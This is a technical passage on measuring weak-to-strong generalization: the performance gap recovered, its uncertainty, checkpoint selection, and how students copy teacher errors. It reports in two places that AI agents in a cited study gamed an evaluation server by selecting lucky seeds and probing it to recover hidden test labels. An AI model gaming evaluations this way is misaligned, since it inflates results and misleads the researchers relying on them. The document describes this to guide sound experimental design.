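A few-shot baseline puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that five examples with true labels helped small models little, but brought the largest models close to the performance of fine-tuning on true labels for many tasks. This baseline is a useful sign of how easily a model's knowledge can be drawn out, but comparing it with the student is unfair because the student has no true labels. A fair comparison takes the five labels from the teacher. Prompting with these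 weak labels did worse than prompting with true labels, but for the largest students it matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

These baselines depend on the prompt, and a careless prompt makes the student look better by comparison. Wen and colleagues used a highly optimised prompt for theirs. Strong baselines may also be somewhat inflated. Burns and colleagues suspect that many benchmark questions appeared in some form in the pretraining data, and that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

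### Which checkpoint to report

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, whose true accuracy can differ widely. Choosing the checkpoint with the best true-label score gives the student help from true labels that wouldn't be available in the situation the experiment imitates. Using a separate validation set avoids reusing the test set, but the choice still depends on true labels.

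Researchers may fix the number of passes in advance and report the student's last checkpoint, or choose the checkpoint that agrees best with held-out weak labels. They may use held-out true labels to choose the ceiling's checkpoint, since that model trains on true labels anyway, but they shouldn't use the test set for either model.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compare the results of different rules. They corrupted the training and validation labels of medical images and recorded three test accuracies for each method: the best at any point in training, the accuracy at the checkpoint that scored highest on the noisy validation labels, and the average over the last few passes through the training data. The figures below are averages over three random seeds for ordinary training on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images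 in nine classes.

| Wrong labels | Best | Chosen on noisy labels | Last passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| 50%, random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| 50%, plausible mistakes | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| 90%, random | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |

When half of the labels are wrong at random, the same method scores 94% or 52% depending on the rule for selecting a checkpoint. Selecting on noisy labels requires no true labels and comes within a percentage point of the best checkpoint's score. It does nearly as well in the third row, where a trained network generated the wrong labels to resemble real confusions.

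The rule breaks down at 90% noise. Under the formula that Ma and colleagues give, the correct class keeps 10% of the labels and each of the eight wrong classes receives about 11%, so a checkpoint does well on these labels by avoiding the correct answer. The turning point is a noise rate of 8/9, or about 89%, with nine classes and one half for yes-or-no questions.

Selection can also fail at lower noise rates. On blood-cell images with plausible mistakes in 50% of the labels, a model trained with a noise-tolerant loss scored 86.8% at its best checkpoint and 76.2% at the selected one. A few entries in the benchmark should be read with caution because they list a higher score for the selected checkpoint than for the best one, which is impossible by definition.

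A weak teacher is a harder case than any of these. In Ma and colleagues' synthetic data, which images get a wrong label is largely random. A weak teacher, however, makes the same kinds of mistakes on the validation examples as on the training examples, so selection can favour a student that has learned those mistakes.

### Mistakes and the direction of their effect

Most setup errors make the student look better than it is. The table, whose scores are invented, starts from a sound experiment and changes one thing at a time.

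| Setup | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Teacher labels its own training data | 70% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Undertrained ceiling | 70% | 80% | 85% | 67% |
| Student tuned on the test set | 70% | 82% | 90% | 60% |
| Ceiling has twice the student's data | 70% | 80% | 92% | 45% |

A teacher that labels its own training data was trained on the correct answers, so it might be right on 95% of those examples but only 70% of new ones. The student would then learn from labels that are 95% correct but be compared with a teacher that scores 70%, which would overstate its gain over the teacher. Splitting related examples between the teacher's and student's halves of the data has a similar but milder effect. Both problems are easy to detect when true labels exist, because the accuracy of the weak labels on the student's half should match the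 teacher's test accuracy, apart from chance variation. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the teacher and had it label ImageNet's validation images, which it hadn't trained on.

An undertrained ceiling is harder to notice because its low score looks like the result of a difficult task. It often happens when researchers try dozens of training recipes for the student but only one for the ceiling. It exaggerates the PGR in either direction, so a student that falls below its teacher will look even worse.

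Anyone who can see test scores can tune on the test set, even without seeing its labels. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods without access to the true labels. The agents could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and they used these scores to pick out lucky random seeds. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Human researchers who check the test score after every change also tune on the test set, but more slowly. Burns and colleagues reduced the risk by tuning only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, which left GPT-4 and most of the datasets for the final runs.

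Patterns in the data can also inflate the student's score. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics task, where the model judges whether a solution is correct, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. A student can exploit this without learning anything from the teacher or using what it knows about mathematics. For the coding task, Wen and colleagues had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level, but the agents found another pattern by grouping solutions by the model that wrote them. A second test set from a different source can expose shortcuts that exist only in the original data. For the chat task, Wen and colleagues trained on two collections of human preferences and tested on held-out examples from both, as well as on two separate benchmarks.

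## Calculating how much of the gap was recovered

Three scores on the same test set are enough to calculate the performance gap recovered. Write $T$, $S$ and $C$ for the accuracy of the teacher, the student and the ceiling, all against true labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S-T}{C-T}.$$

In the running example of 1,000 questions, the teacher scores 70%, the student scores 78.5%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student recovers 8.5 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.43.

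A PGR of 0 means that the student and teacher are equally accurate. The student may give exactly the same answers as the teacher, or it may have corrected 100 of the teacher's errors and made 100 new ones. A PGR of 1 means that the student is as accurate as the ceiling, though their answers may differ. The student is less accurate than its teacher when PGR is below 0, and more accurate than the ceiling when PGR is above 1.

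PGR is meaningful only when the ceiling is clearly better than the teacher. If the teacher scores 70%, the student 65% and the ceiling 69%, the student is the worst of the three, yet its PGR is $-5/-1$, or 500%. A very small gap can also produce enormous values. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports PGRs as extreme as 1537.5% and −1315.4% for reward models trained with several weak-to-strong methods. A gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 points would give 1537.5%. The paper also reports the gain in percentage points, which is more useful in such cases.

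### A higher score with a lower PGR

Burns and colleagues' image experiment shows why PGR is a poor way to choose between students. AlexNet, the teacher, labelled 40,000 ImageNet images. The students were linear classifiers on the features of two DINO models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, which had learned from images without labels. The test set had 10,000 images.

| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
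|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Gain over teacher | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Remaining gap to ceiling | 3.0 points | 10.7 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

(The rounded scores give 57.7% for the first student, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

The ViT-B/8 student is more accurate and improved more on the teacher, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. It is still the better choice for anyone who needs an image classifier. PGR measures the share of each model's potential gain from true labels that it achieved with AlexNet's labels.

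The PGR can also differ between experiments on the same pair of models. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used AlexNet and the ViT-B/8 model again. Averaged over ten runs, their teacher scored 54.9%, their student 66.8% and their ceiling 74.5%, which gives a PGR of about 61% instead of 41.5%. Their teacher was slightly weaker than Burns and colleagues', but substituting the latter's 56.6% would still give a PGR of 57%. Most of the difference comes from the better student, which may have improved because Jeon and colleagues searched over learning rates and training lengths.

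### How uncertain a PGR is

Each accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of questions. An accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ questions has a variance of about $A(1-A)/n$. For the teacher in the running example, that is a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. To find out how such errors affect the PGR, change one score slightly and hold the other two fixed:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial S} = \frac{1}{C-T}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial C} = -\frac{\text{PGR}}{C-T}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial T} = -\frac{1-\text{PGR}}{C-T}.$$

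If the errors in the three scores are small and independent, the variance of the PGR is the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by the square of its derivative:

$$\text{Var(PGR)} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(S) + \text{PGR}^2\,\text{Var}(C) + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\text{Var}(T)}{(C-T)^2}.$$

The denominator of PGR, the gap itself, usually matters most. The table compares the running example with a second experiment that has the same PGR but a much smaller gap. Both use 1,000 questions.

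| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, student, ceiling | 70%, 78.5%, 90% | 70%, 71.3%, 73% |
| Gap | 20 points | 3 points |
| PGR | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Standard error | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Two standard errors either side | 0.27 to 0.58 | −0.7 to 1.6 |

The standard error of the second PGR is so large that the student could be worse than its teacher or better than the ceiling. Reducing it to 0.08 would take about 54,000 questions. Even with the large AlexNet test set, this formula gives standard errors of roughly 0.08 and 0.03 for the two PGRs.

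For the narrow gap, the formula is unreliable. The gap of 3 points has a standard error of 2 points, so the true gap could be close to zero, where small changes in the gap cause large changes in the ratio. A bootstrap can check for this problem by drawing 1,000 questions from the test set at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the PGR, and repeating the process several thousand times. If many of the redrawn gaps are near zero or negative, the test set is too small to support a PGR, and the gain in points is the better figure to report.

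Correcting one of the student's answers raises the PGR by $1/(n(C-T))$, which is half a percentage point with the wide gap and 3.3 points with the narrow one. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, AI agents exploited this to find the true labels of test questions. They submitted both possible answers to a question, left every other prediction unchanged and saw which version scored higher. This is a reason not to return exact PGRs to anyone who can submit predictions repeatedly.

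### Pairing, seeds and averages

The formula treats the three scores as independent, but the models normally answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for all of them. The three derivatives sum to zero, so a test set that happens to be easy and raises every score equally leaves the PGR where it was. To take this into account, calculate for each question $i$

$$z_i = s_i - \text{PGR}\cdot c_i - (1-\text{PGR})\cdot t_i,$$

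where $s_i$, $c_i$ and $t_i$ are 1 if the student, ceiling or teacher is right and 0 if not. The standard error of the PGR is then the standard deviation of the $z_i$ divided by $(C-T)\sqrt{n}$.

In the running example, suppose the ceiling model correctly answers 650 of the 665 questions that teacher and student both get right, 115 of the 180 they both get wrong, 110 of the 120 where the student corrects the teacher, and 25 of the 35 where the student makes a new error. The standard error then falls from 0.08 to 0.05. The calculation doesn't require running the models again if the researchers saved each model's answers.

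Pairing also helps test whether the student beats its teacher at all. An exact paired test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, here 120 against 35. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these 155 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split this uneven would be extremely rare. *Trust Functions* uses an exact paired test to compare students with their ceilings, and describes the recovery as near-lossless when the test finds no significant difference. That description is less well supported when the test set is small, because the test can then miss a real difference.

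None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. A different seed changes the student, the teacher and the ceiling, so ideally researchers repeat the whole experiment with several seeds. They should also state what their error bars show, because the standard deviation across seeds measures how much runs vary, while the standard error of the mean measures how precisely the average is known and shrinks as runs are added. Wen and colleagues' error bars show the standard error of the mean.

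The result also depends on whether you average the runs' scores before computing PGR or average their PGRs. Suppose one run gains 5 points over a gap of 10, and another loses 1 point over a gap of 1. Their PGRs are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. Averaging the scores first gives a mean gain of 2 points over a mean gap of 5.5, or 36%. I'd average the scores first, as Le and colleagues do over three seeds, because runs with tiny gaps then can't dominate the result. Jeon and colleagues report a PGR of 4.2% for plain training on wildlife camera images, but their published mean scores give 5.9%. Averaging the PGRs of individual runs could explain the difference.

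Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across tasks. The median keeps one task with a tiny gap from distorting the summary, but it also hides how much tasks differ. For example, the median PGR could be 50% even if PGR were negative on several of the 22 datasets.

The choice of statistical test can also affect comparisons of methods across datasets. EleutherAI found that adding a term that rewards confident predictions helped on 16 of 21 datasets. A paired t-test, which compares the mean difference with its variation across datasets, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.079. A test that only counted wins would have given about 0.01. The spread in p-values suggests that some of the five losses were large compared with the typical win.

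### Accuracy, log-odds and other scales

Replacing accuracy with error rate doesn't change the PGR, nor does any other rescaling that multiplies all three scores by the same number or adds the same number to each. A rescaling that stretches some parts of the range more than others does change it. One common example is log-odds, $\ln(A/(1-A))$, which counts an improvement from 90% to 95% as much larger than one from 50% to 55%. In the running example, the scores become 0.85, 1.30 and 2.20, and

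$$\text{PGR}_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{1.30-0.85}{2.20-0.85} = 0.33.$$

The student now seems to have recovered a third of the gap instead of 43%, because the log-odds scale gives more weight to the last few points below the ceiling, which the student didn't gain. Both figures are valid: accuracy is the natural scale if every error is equally bad, and log-odds suits someone who cares about halving the number of errors. In the narrow-gap experiment, PGR is 0.43 on both scales, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. A change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can't turn a negative PGR positive or move a PGR from below 1 to above 1.

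The same problem arises with losses. Suppose the teacher's mean squared error is 0.16, the student's is 0.09 and the ceiling's is 0.04. The PGR is 0.07/0.12, or 58%. Many papers take square roots to get errors in the original units, which gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and a PGR of 50%. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR with excess risk, the expected loss above the lowest achievable. Subtracting that minimum doesn't change the PGR, because it cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, but the choice of loss still affects the result.

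EleutherAI calculates PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff score that separates yes from no. Two models with the same accuracy can have different AUCs, so converting EleutherAI's PGRs into accuracy-based ones requires the models' predictions.

### Errors in the test labels

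The reference answers in a test set contain some mistakes, and their effect on the PGR depends on whether they resemble the teacher's. Mistakes that are independent of the models follow the earlier formula for random flips, which turns a true accuracy $A$ into a measured $\eta + (1-2\eta)A$, with $\eta$ the share of wrong labels. The constant disappears when one score is subtracted from another, and the factor $(1-2\eta)$ cancels from the ratio:

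$$\frac{(1-2\eta)(S-T)}{(1-2\eta)(C-T)} = \frac{S-T}{C-T}.$$

With 5% of the labels wrong, the running example's scores become 68%, 75.65% and 86%, and the PGR is still 0.425. But the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, so the standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.09.

Errors in the reference answers don't cancel out of the PGR when the teacher makes the same errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the teacher gives the same wrong answer each time. Its measured score rises from 70% to 75%. The student gives the same wrong answer on 30 of these questions and the right answer on the other 20, so it gains credit for 30 and loses credit for 20, and its score rises from 78.5% to 79.5%. The ceiling model gives the same wrong answer on 10 and the right answer on 40, so its score falls from 90% to 87%. The measured PGR is then 4.5/12, or 0.38, instead of 0.43.

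The bias can also go the other way. If a student with the same true accuracy had repeated 40 of the 50 answers, it would have scored 81.5%, giving a PGR of 0.54. Shared mistakes are plausible whenever the same people, or the same language model, labelled both the test set and the teacher's training examples. The teacher can learn its annotators' recurring mistakes, which are then scored as correct on the test. An inexpensive way to look for such mistakes is to have other experts recheck a sample of the questions on which the ceiling model's answer differs from the reference answer.

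### What plain training has recovered

Burns and colleagues' 2023 results remain the usual comparison for training on weak labels with no special loss or selection of examples. On the language benchmarks, strong students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers. The PGR rose with the size of both teacher and student and was often above 50% for the largest students. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding a confidence term to the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

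On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, the PGR fell as the student grew. With the smallest teachers, students of different sizes had about the same accuracy while their ceilings kept rising, so a falling PGR didn't mean larger students were worse. In reward modelling, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

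More recent measurements vary just as widely. The scores in the table are accuracies, except in the third row, which gives the share of comparisons the model's replies won, as judged by GPT-4o. I calculated the PGRs from the published scores.

| Source | Teacher → student | Task | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon reviews | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 31% |
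| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B → 7B | Amazon reviews | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 53% |
| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B → 7B | Harmless replies | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |
| *Trust Functions* | OLMo2-1B → 13B | Multiple-choice questions | 43.1% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% |
| *Trust Functions* | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | Multiple-choice questions | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% |

The two results on Amazon reviews come from gaps of less than 2 points, so the difference between 31% and 53% may not mean much. In the last two rows, the PGR is high partly because the students were far better than their teachers before any training. The teachers were small models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. The untrained OLMo2-13B scored 73.8%, which already corresponds to a PGR of 81%, and training on the weak labels added less than a point of accuracy. The untrained Qwen3-14B scored 79.4%, a PGR of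 78%, but training on the weak labels improved it considerably.

*Trust Functions* avoids this problem with its own measure, recovery, which replaces the teacher's score in the formula with the untrained student's. By that measure, OLMo2-13B recovered 12% and Qwen3-14B recovered 87%. For the same OLMo2 run, the formula gives 83% when it uses the teacher's score.

Learning from preferences remains difficult with newer models. Wen and colleagues tuned four existing methods, including plain training, on chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Le and colleagues used plain training to fit Qwen3-8B to labels from Qwen3-1.7B, and the student scored 1.48 points higher than its teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data. When they tested the same models on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset, the student was only 0.52 points ahead.

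Negative PGRs are also more common than the 2023 results suggest, at least when the teacher has to label unfamiliar examples. Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet images and had it label images with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19. Plain training also had a slightly negative PGR on satellite images from a different period.

### What to report alongside the PGR

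Readers need the three raw scores to check and reinterpret a PGR. With them, readers can see how large the gap is, including when the ceiling is barely better than the teacher, and can recalculate the PGR on another scale. A paper should also include the strong model's score before training on the weak labels, as the OLMo2 result shows.

If the teacher was trained on true labels, it is also useful to compare the student with the strong model fine-tuned directly on those few labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* divides that model's excess risk by the student's. A ratio below 1 means that fine-tuning directly on the true labels is more accurate and takes less compute, even if the PGR is high.

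Researchers should state what the uncertainty covers, such as the choice of test questions, the random seeds or both. The remaining gap, $C-S$, is the performance lost by using weak labels, in percentage points, and decisions often depend on it. In a yes-or-no experiment, readers also need to know how often the student and teacher agree to calculate error copying.

A complete statement for the running example would be: "On 1,000 test questions, the teacher scored 70.0%, the student 78.5% and the ceiling 90.0%. Based on one training run, the PGR was 0.43, with a standard error of 0.05 from the choice of questions. The remaining gap was 11.5 points, and the student and teacher agreed on 84.5% of the questions."

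## Finding out which teacher errors the student copies

An agreement rate of 84.5% combines cases where the student is right to follow the teacher with cases where it copies an error. Researchers therefore calculate agreement separately on the test questions the teacher gets right, which gives the rate $p$ from the accounting identities, and on those it gets wrong, which gives $q$, the rate of error copying.

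### A baseline for copied errors

A student can repeat its teacher's wrong answer without having learned it from the teacher, because some questions mislead both models. The ceiling model shows how often this happens, since it has the same pretraining as the student but was not trained on weak labels. These are the counts from the saved answers in the running example.

| | Teacher right (700) | Teacher wrong (300) | All 1,000 |
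|---|---|---|---|
| Student gives the teacher's answer | 665 (95%) | 180 (60%) | 84.5% |
| Ceiling gives the teacher's answer | 675 (96%) | 75 (25%) | 75.0% |

The student repeats 60% of the teacher's errors, while the ceiling model, which is trained on true labels, repeats 25%. The ceiling model also makes 65 of the student's 180 repeated errors. It answers the other 115 questions correctly, so those are the errors that the weak labels most plausibly caused.

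The baseline also matters for overall agreement. Rearranging the formula for agreement gives

$$\text{agreement} - a = (1-a)q - a(1-p),$$

which is the share of repeated errors minus the share of new ones. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy on language tasks, chess and reward modelling alike, and took this as a sign that students imitate errors. It does show that repeated errors outnumber new ones. But the ceiling in the example agrees with the teacher on 75% of questions, which is also above the teacher's accuracy of 70%. Agreement well above the ceiling's is better evidence of copying.

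$q$ is estimated only from the questions the teacher gets wrong, so it is less precise than overall agreement. With 300 mistakes, a $q$ of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.03. A teacher that is right 90% of the time makes only 100 mistakes on 1,000 questions, which raises the standard error to 0.05. Comparing the $q$ of two students of such a teacher may take several thousand test questions.

When questions have more than two possible answers, it helps to divide the teacher's mistakes into three groups, according to whether the student gives the same wrong answer, a different wrong answer or the right answer. Only the first group can contain copied errors, and random guessing is a poor baseline for how often the two models would match without copying. If two models choose at random among three wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time, but real models agree far more often. In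 *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although none of them had trained on another's labels for the test.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar statistic, the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong. Two of the models it compares, which have no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This rate differs from $q$, which is calculated over all of the teacher's mistakes, including those the student corrects. On a yes-or-no task, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the rate is always 100% and therefore uninformative.

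### Following both rates through training

A single pair of rates describes one checkpoint. Calculating them at regular intervals shows when the student learns the task and when it learns the errors. On a yes-or-no task, the student's true accuracy changes between two checkpoints by

$$a\,\Delta p - (1-a)\,\Delta q,$$

where $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$ are the changes in the two rates. With a teacher that is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls once $q$ rises more than 2.3 times as fast as $p$. With a 90% teacher, $q$ would have to rise more than nine times as fast. The curves read as follows.

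| Agreement where the teacher is right | Agreement where the teacher is wrong | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays near the ceiling's rate | The student is learning the task without the errors, and training can continue |
| Rises early, then levels off | Starts rising later | The student learned the task before the errors, and an earlier checkpoint is better |
| Rises | Rises equally fast from the same starting point | The errors are as easy to learn as the task, and the student can't beat its teacher |
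| Stays near 50% | Stays near 50% | The student has learned little of either |

*From Linear to Nonlinear*, a theoretical analysis of a small network, describes the best case. If there is enough data and training stops at the right time, the student predicts the true label for every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled, so $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0 on the training data.

Real students trained on a weak model's labels often follow the second row of the table. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling runs, true accuracy typically kept rising throughout training when teacher and student were close in size. When the student was much larger, true accuracy often peaked and fell before the student had seen the whole dataset once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it sees repeatedly, can't explain a decline within a single pass, so the student must be learning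 something that predicts the teacher's mistakes on examples it hasn't seen.

Burns and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by training for too long by comparing the final checkpoint with the one that had the best true-label score. On the language benchmarks, the PGR at the best checkpoint was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training and about 10 points higher than at the checkpoint chosen on weak labels. Choosing on weak labels avoided only about a third of the loss. In reward modelling, the best checkpoint was typically about 5 points better than the last.

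The loss was greater when the student and teacher differed greatly in size. In those language runs, choosing the checkpoint on true labels instead of weak ones added 15 points under plain training, but only about 5 when Burns and colleagues added the term that rewards confident predictions. They found that this term made the student agree less with the teacher, mainly where the teacher was wrong. Yao and colleagues warn that too much optimisation can make the student rely too heavily on the weak labels.

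Early stopping may be unnecessary when label errors are random. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, deep image classifiers trained on heavily corrupted labels reached their best test performance after fitting every wrong training label. Memorising an unpredictable error on one image need not affect predictions on others. This doesn't always hold, though. Ma and colleagues' medical image classifier lost more than 40 points of accuracy by the end of training when half its training labels were randomly wrong. A late fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a student has learned systematic errors. A rise in $q$ on *new* examples is more direct evidence, because random flips on the training set don't predict which test questions the teacher will get wrong.

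As mentioned earlier, Burns and colleagues' larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors. This held even without early stopping and when cross-entropy replaced agreement as the measure. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier distillation experiments, including those of Furlanello and colleagues, also found it surprisingly hard for one model to match another's predictions. But larger models also know more, so they would repeat fewer of the teacher's errors even after training on true labels, which explains part of the trend. To find out whether they also resist copying, one would have to compare each student's $q$ with that of a ceiling of the same size.

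### The same number of errors, with different results

Real teachers that differ in accuracy also differ in the kinds of errors they make, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the student. Burns and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with artificial errors.

In the experiment with linear classifiers on science questions, described earlier, the student hardly improved on a teacher whose errors it could reproduce exactly, but it filtered out most of the errors when the same share of labels was flipped at random. The teachers used the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 of a language model's features and were 57.6% to 84.5% accurate. Each teacher trained on 10,000 examples and produced hard labels for 13,000 more. The student agreed with these teachers much more often than they were correct, but less than 100% of the time, probably because it had limited data and a light penalty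 on large parameters.

The version that combined both kinds of error used the teacher with 300 features, which was right 80.3% of the time. Flipping a random 10% of its labels would reduce their accuracy to about 74%, yet a student trained on such labels still reached close to 80% accuracy. The labels from the teacher with 100 features were 75.8% accurate, and its student did little better. The less accurate labels produced the better student because a larger share of their errors was random.

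Burns and colleagues then went beyond the choice between random and perfectly learnable errors. For each of several language datasets, they compared the real weak teacher's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They made each artificial set by starting from the true labels and flipping some of them according to one of these rules:

- flip examples at random;
- flip the longest examples;
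- flip the shortest examples;
- flip the examples on which the ceiling model is least confident;
- flip the examples on which the ceiling model is most confidently correct.

The length-based rules create a bias that is easy to learn, because the student only has to detect how long the text is. Flipping the ceiling's most confident answers is adversarial, because the labels then contradict what the strong model knows best. On the three datasets for which Burns and colleagues plotted the results, PGR varied widely between the six sets of labels, even though all six had the same accuracy.

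Agreement during training also differed by type of error. With the real weak teacher, students often improved for a while and then learned its errors. When the labels of the longest examples were flipped, students learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training without learning the wrong labels. An experimenter can therefore easily get a high PGR by choosing errors that students are less likely to copy. Burns and colleagues caution that such errors may be very unlike those of human supervisors.

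In the third experiment, every prompt included the teacher's label, and average PGR under plain training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although students still recovered a meaningful share of the gap on several tasks. Adding the labels to the prompts doesn't change the teacher's accuracy or the student's pretrained knowledge, so the fall in PGR must come from how easily the student can imitate the labels.

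All three experiments show that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. The evidence is strong because Burns and colleagues held accuracy fixed while changing the errors or how easily the student could copy them. Li and Cai prove the same point for squared error by constructing two cases. The teachers' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

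*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) discusses an earlier comparison of wrong labels, grammatical mistakes and typing errors in fine-tuning data, covering three model families and three tasks. Wrong labels did the most damage, but the comparison never varied the structure of the label errors, so the damage measured at a given error rate may not apply to a weak teacher's labels.

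### When teacher and student already share errors

Experiments with artificial errors show what can happen, but someone choosing a real teacher wants to predict how much the student will gain. One possible clue is whether the teacher and student make the same mistakes before the student trains on weak labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity after allowing for the models' accuracies. Two accurate models will often be right together by chance, so raw agreement would make them look similar. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this with

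$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Their version adds little on yes-or-no tasks.

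Suppose a teacher is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions and the student, before training, is wrong on 250. If their errors were independent, we would expect both models to be right or both to be wrong on 60% of questions. If they share 75 errors, the observed rate is also 60%, so $\kappa$ is 0. If they share 150 errors, the observed rate is 75%, and $\kappa$ is $(0.75 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 0.38. The teacher's accuracy is 70% in both cases.

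Goel and colleagues paired each of four teachers (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks, for 180 runs. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. The teachers averaged 79.2% and the ceilings 86.3%, so the PGR was 46%. Goel and colleagues define gain as the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, which here was 7.4 points. The students outperformed their teachers by an average of 3.3 points.

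Students improved more on tasks where their initial errors were less similar to the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Part of this correlation probably arises because a strong model that starts near chance on a task disagrees with its teacher a lot and also has plenty of room to improve, whatever errors the labels contain. After controlling for the difference in starting accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation was −0.35. Based on the squared correlations, similarity accounts for 72% of the variation in improvement without the control and about 12% of the remaining variation with it.

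Even the weaker correlation needs some caution. Similarity varied mainly between tasks and very little between model pairs on the same task, so the 180 runs provide fewer than 180 independent comparisons. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker teachers because the student's accuracy fell on some tasks, and including those teachers might have strengthened or weakened the correlation. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. The result is consistent with the idea that the kind of errors matters as well as their number, but Burns and colleagues' controlled experiments are stronger evidence for it.

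Goel and colleagues' breakdown of the test questions is more informative about copying. They divided the questions by whether the teacher was right and whether the ceiling was right, and calculated the trained student's accuracy in each group. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the results were:

| | Ceiling right | Ceiling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | 97.2% | 42.2% |
| **Teacher wrong** | 71.9% | 12.2% |

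Because the tasks are yes-or-no, the bottom row shows that the student repeated about 28% of the teacher's errors that the ceiling avoided and 88% of those the ceiling also made. At least one of the teacher and the ceiling was right on 89.2% of questions, so both were wrong on 10.8%. The teacher alone was wrong on about another 10%. Multiplying these shares by the 28% and 88% rates suggests that roughly three quarters of the errors the student repeated were ones the ceiling also made, though averages over different tasks don't combine exactly. Counting every repeated error as copied would therefore have greatly exaggerated the damage done by the weak labels. The confidence term, which Goel and colleagues used throughout, probably also reduced copying.

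Some of the remaining 28% is probably due to chance. Training the same model on a different random half of the data changed about 10% of its predictions, even with true labels. Training a second ceiling model with another seed or another half of the data would show how much of the difference between student and ceiling comes from this variation.

On its training examples, the student repeated about 44% of the teacher's errors that the ceiling avoided, compared with 28% on new questions. The student thus fitted some wrong labels without adopting the rule behind them. Researchers should measure $q$ on held-out questions, because a training-set value would overstate how much of the teacher's behaviour the student will carry over to new questions.

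When the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong (the top right cell of the table), the student was right 42% of the time, far more often than when both were wrong. A student can evidently learn things from its teacher that the strong model doesn't learn from true labels, which is one way to exceed the ceiling.

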